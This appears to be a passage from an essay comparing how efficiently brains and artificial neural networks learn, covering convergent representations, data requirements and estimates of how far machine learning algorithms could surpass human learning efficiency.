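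Tests on artificial networks have had mixed results. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several biologically plausible rules did much worse than backpropagation at recognising objects in photographs. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation with a rule that lets the backward connections learn their own strengths. If the brain uses something like that rule, it loses little accuracy by learning locally. If it uses one of the weaker rules, a machine with exact slopes has an advantage that we couldn't discover by comparing animals, because no animal has them.

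In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of backpropagation, suggested that it might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. A language model (a network that learns by predicting text) had perhaps a trillion connections, about a hundredth as many as a person, yet stored far more facts than any person. This comparison favors backpropagation for a given number of connections, but favors the brain for a given amount of experience, because Cannell estimates that GPT-4, a leading language model of the time, may have been trained on a thousand lifetimes' worth of text.

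Brains also have to learn some things many times over. A common kind of artificial vision network learns to detect an edge once and applies the same detector everywhere in the image. A brain can't copy the strengths of its synapses from one place to another, so each patch of the visual cortex has to develop its own detectors. Cannell accepts that the network's advantage makes the brain's performance on vision somewhat more impressive. Reusing one detector across the whole image is also an algorithm that no brain can run.

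### Do artificial networks arrive at the same solutions?

Artificial networks offer a partly independent test of convergence from outside biology. Their chips and training methods were not inherited from the common ancestor of birds and mammals, but some of their design was copied from brains. Solé and Seoane describe how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on real ones, which fire when their combined input exceeds a threshold. Engineers also copied the arrangement of vision into successive stages, and similarities that were copied are not evidence of convergence.

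Other similarities appeared during training. Solé and Seoane report that units in trained vision networks often respond to the same features as neurons in the visual cortex. Physicists have shown that edges are the simplest informative feature of natural images, which would explain why a retina and an artificial network both detect them. In networks trained to recognise objects, the activity of some units also tracked that of neurons in the parts of the human brain that recognise objects. Researchers have since found similar matches for hearing and language.

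Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, explain these matches by a shared need to predict the world with limited resources. A system can rely on a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, but it needs more resources to compensate in each new setting where the shortcut fails. Relying on features that hold in every setting takes fewer resources in the long run. Dittrich and Kinne cite a blowfly whose motion-sensitive neurons carry up to about 90% of the theoretical maximum information, which leaves almost no room for improvement in that one circuit. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that brains and networks process similar images and do similar tasks. To distinguish between the two explanations, they propose varying the settings in which a network trains while keeping its design and data fixed.

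In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder trained a network to sort photographs into categories, then showed it patterns of dots. About a tenth of the units in its last processing layer responded most to a particular number of dots, although the researchers had not trained the network to count. As with neurons in crows and monkeys, units tuned to larger numbers responded to a wider range around them. But in 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found such units in untrained networks with random connections. Number tuning therefore does not require learning, and its presence in crows, monkeys and machines is poor evidence that they learn in the same way.

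Grid cells have a similar history. These neurons, first described in rats, fire whenever the animal stands at one of a set of points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its speed and direction, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns, which many people took as a sign that grids are the best solution. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete then trained thousands of such networks with different settings and reported in 2022 that most learned to track position but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on details such as the exact shape of the signals chosen as training targets. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that theory can predict which settings produce grids. Even so, the networks without grids show that the task has other adequate solutions, at least when only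 accuracy counts. Grids might still save energy or neurons, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

The broadest claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on one model of the world. To test this, they checked whether pictures that a vision network treats as similar have captions that a language model treats as similar. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a complete match.

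Later tests have narrowed the claim. In 2025 Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared many vision networks and found that the features most networks share are the ones that best match human brain scans. They found that fewer than ten such features per network account for most of the match. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, although networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

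Language models are a poor test of convergence with human thought because their similarities to people are like traits inherited from an ancestor. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell points out that a network trained on the internet is partly copying the minds of the people who wrote its training text. He uses this to explain why language models share some human biases and, like people, struggled to multiply large numbers.

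Engineers also reinvent the same designs. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 features of neural networks that were each invented three to five times by separate groups. One is attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Spiro takes this repetition as a sign that few good solutions exist. But the inventors read each other's papers and used similar chips, so their inventions are less independent than the evolution of intelligence in crows and apes. The evidence about which changes improve performance is also doubtful. None of the 140 changes that Spiro collected by hand improved it, but 15% of the 795 that language models extracted from papers did. Spiro attributes the gap to the narrower range of experiments in the hand-collected set.

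None of these matches would limit how fast a machine can learn. Two people can end up with the same mental map of a city, one after a day and the other after a year. Brains and networks may arrive at similar representations because of how the world is structured, even if one of them needs far more experience.

### How much experience do machines need?

The largest known difference between brains and machines is how much experience they need. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated in 2023 that language models receive about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. The amounts have since grown, and in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 27 trillion words. Cannell's generous estimate for a person is 10 billion words in a lifetime, based on five words a second for 64 years. Qwen3's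 training data was about 2,700 times that.

This ratio exaggerates how badly the machines learn. The models use the extra text partly to learn dozens of languages and more subjects than any person knows. Developers also have little reason to use less text while it is plentiful. In a contest called BabyLM, researchers trained small models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear in ten years. In the first round, in 2023, some winning entries did better on tests made up largely of grammar than models trained on trillions of words. A machine can therefore learn grammar from human amounts of text, though nobody has shown the same for wider knowledge or reasoning.

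Cannell adds that people learn from their senses as well as from words. He estimates that they take in 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, several times the information in Qwen3's training text if each word carries about ten bits. But most of those bits come from vision, and people who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason well, so the number of bits is a poor measure of useful experience.

Games allow a cleaner comparison. By Cannell's figures, AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, matched human champions after about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as a professional plays in ten years. He gives 100,000 rounds of training on 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, at about 100 positions per game. But he mistakenly states the total as 4 million positions, and so concludes that AlphaZero needed only about 40,000 games, as many as the professional.

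A later program, EfficientZero, reached human-level scores on Atari video games after two hours of play, about as much practice as the human players it was compared with. It learned a model of each game and worked through a huge number of imagined moves. It needed less experience because it used more computation, which moves it along the trade-off between the two but doesn't show that its algorithm is better than the brain's. Cannell thinks that people learn more from each imagined move than such programs do.

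Brains also begin with some inherited structure. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that evolution supplies a series of learning goals that change as the animal grows. A duckling first stores an image of its parent, then uses it to generate goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. A baby's brain might begin with a crude detector for two dots above a line and use whatever it picks out to learn real faces. Such inherited goals would reduce the experience an animal needs by directing it to the right examples. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, and Cannell's estimate for the synapses is about 160,000 times larger. Genes can therefore specify a learning rule, a layout and some goals, but not most of what a person knows.

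Even if today's machines need more experience than brains to learn the same thing, brains may still need far more than the minimum possible. In theory, a learner that could keep every possible explanation in mind would discard half of them with each well-chosen yes-or-no observation, so twenty observations would be enough to pick one explanation out of a million. No brain has the memory or the time to do this for more than a small set of explanations, so the real limit depends on how much computation the learner can do. Researchers could calculate that limit for a task such as Wright's picture matching and see how close magpies come, much as Harper and McAlpine did for the direction of sounds. No one seems to have done this for any of the tests used to compare crows and apes.

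### How far away are the limits?

The best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. They assumed that a future model, which they called GPT-6 before OpenAI released a model of that name, would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each FLOP were as useful as one in a brain, the model would use 100,000 times as much computation as a person, or five orders of magnitude more. They guess that algorithms could then improve on human learning by another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

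Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and the part about surpassing the brain is the least certain. They reason that people spend little of their lives on focused study and could learn from much better material, that brains have to meet biological constraints, that evolution searches blindly, and that people differ widely in ability. The differences between people are good evidence that a typical brain falls short of what its own design allows, because an exceptional mathematician's brain uses about as much energy as anyone else's. They are weaker evidence for a trillionfold gap. Multiplying several gains together also assumes that they do not overlap, but better teaching material might reduce the need for a better algorithm.

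Davidson and colleagues also call the brain severely undertrained. A person has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 10 billion moments of experience, or one moment for every 20,000 synapses. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of computation when it is trained on about 20 tokens per connection. By that standard, the brain is far too large for its training. Cannell replies that the standard applies only where text is plentiful. An animal with a single life to learn from may do best with a huge network and few examples. The brain could therefore use computation much less efficiently than is possible, yet learn from experience nearly as efficiently as possible.

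Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that once AI systems can do all AI research themselves, training efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. About four of these would only match the efficiency of human learning, leaving 2 to 12 beyond it. They describe this estimate as guesswork and a "massive remaining uncertainty". Their simulations give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The ten-year jump is plausible only if the limits are more than ten orders of magnitude away and research keeps producing gains until AI systems get close to them.

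Even the gap between AI and human learning efficiency depends on which AI model is compared. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025. That is 500 times the human figure, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, compared with four or five in the Forethought estimates. The true gap is larger if Grok 4 fell short of a person in the abilities that matter, and smaller if it surpassed people. The human figure is also uncertain, since Cannell's range for 30 years of human learning is 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

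Progress in machine learning algorithms is much easier to measure. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In December 2025 Ho and other colleagues placed the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated a faster rate of progress, though still broadly consistent with earlier work.

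Measures of this progress compare each machine only with earlier machines, so they do not show how far machines are from the brain. By the 1820s engineers had made steam engines several times as efficient as the first ones, but they could not tell from that record how much improvement was left. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the limit depends on the temperatures between which an engine works. Nobody has found an equivalent for learning. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which would close a gap of five orders of magnitude in about 11 years and a gap of 2.7 orders in about six. Both estimates use the same rate of progress, so the five-year difference comes entirely from assumptions about the brain and the machine at the start.
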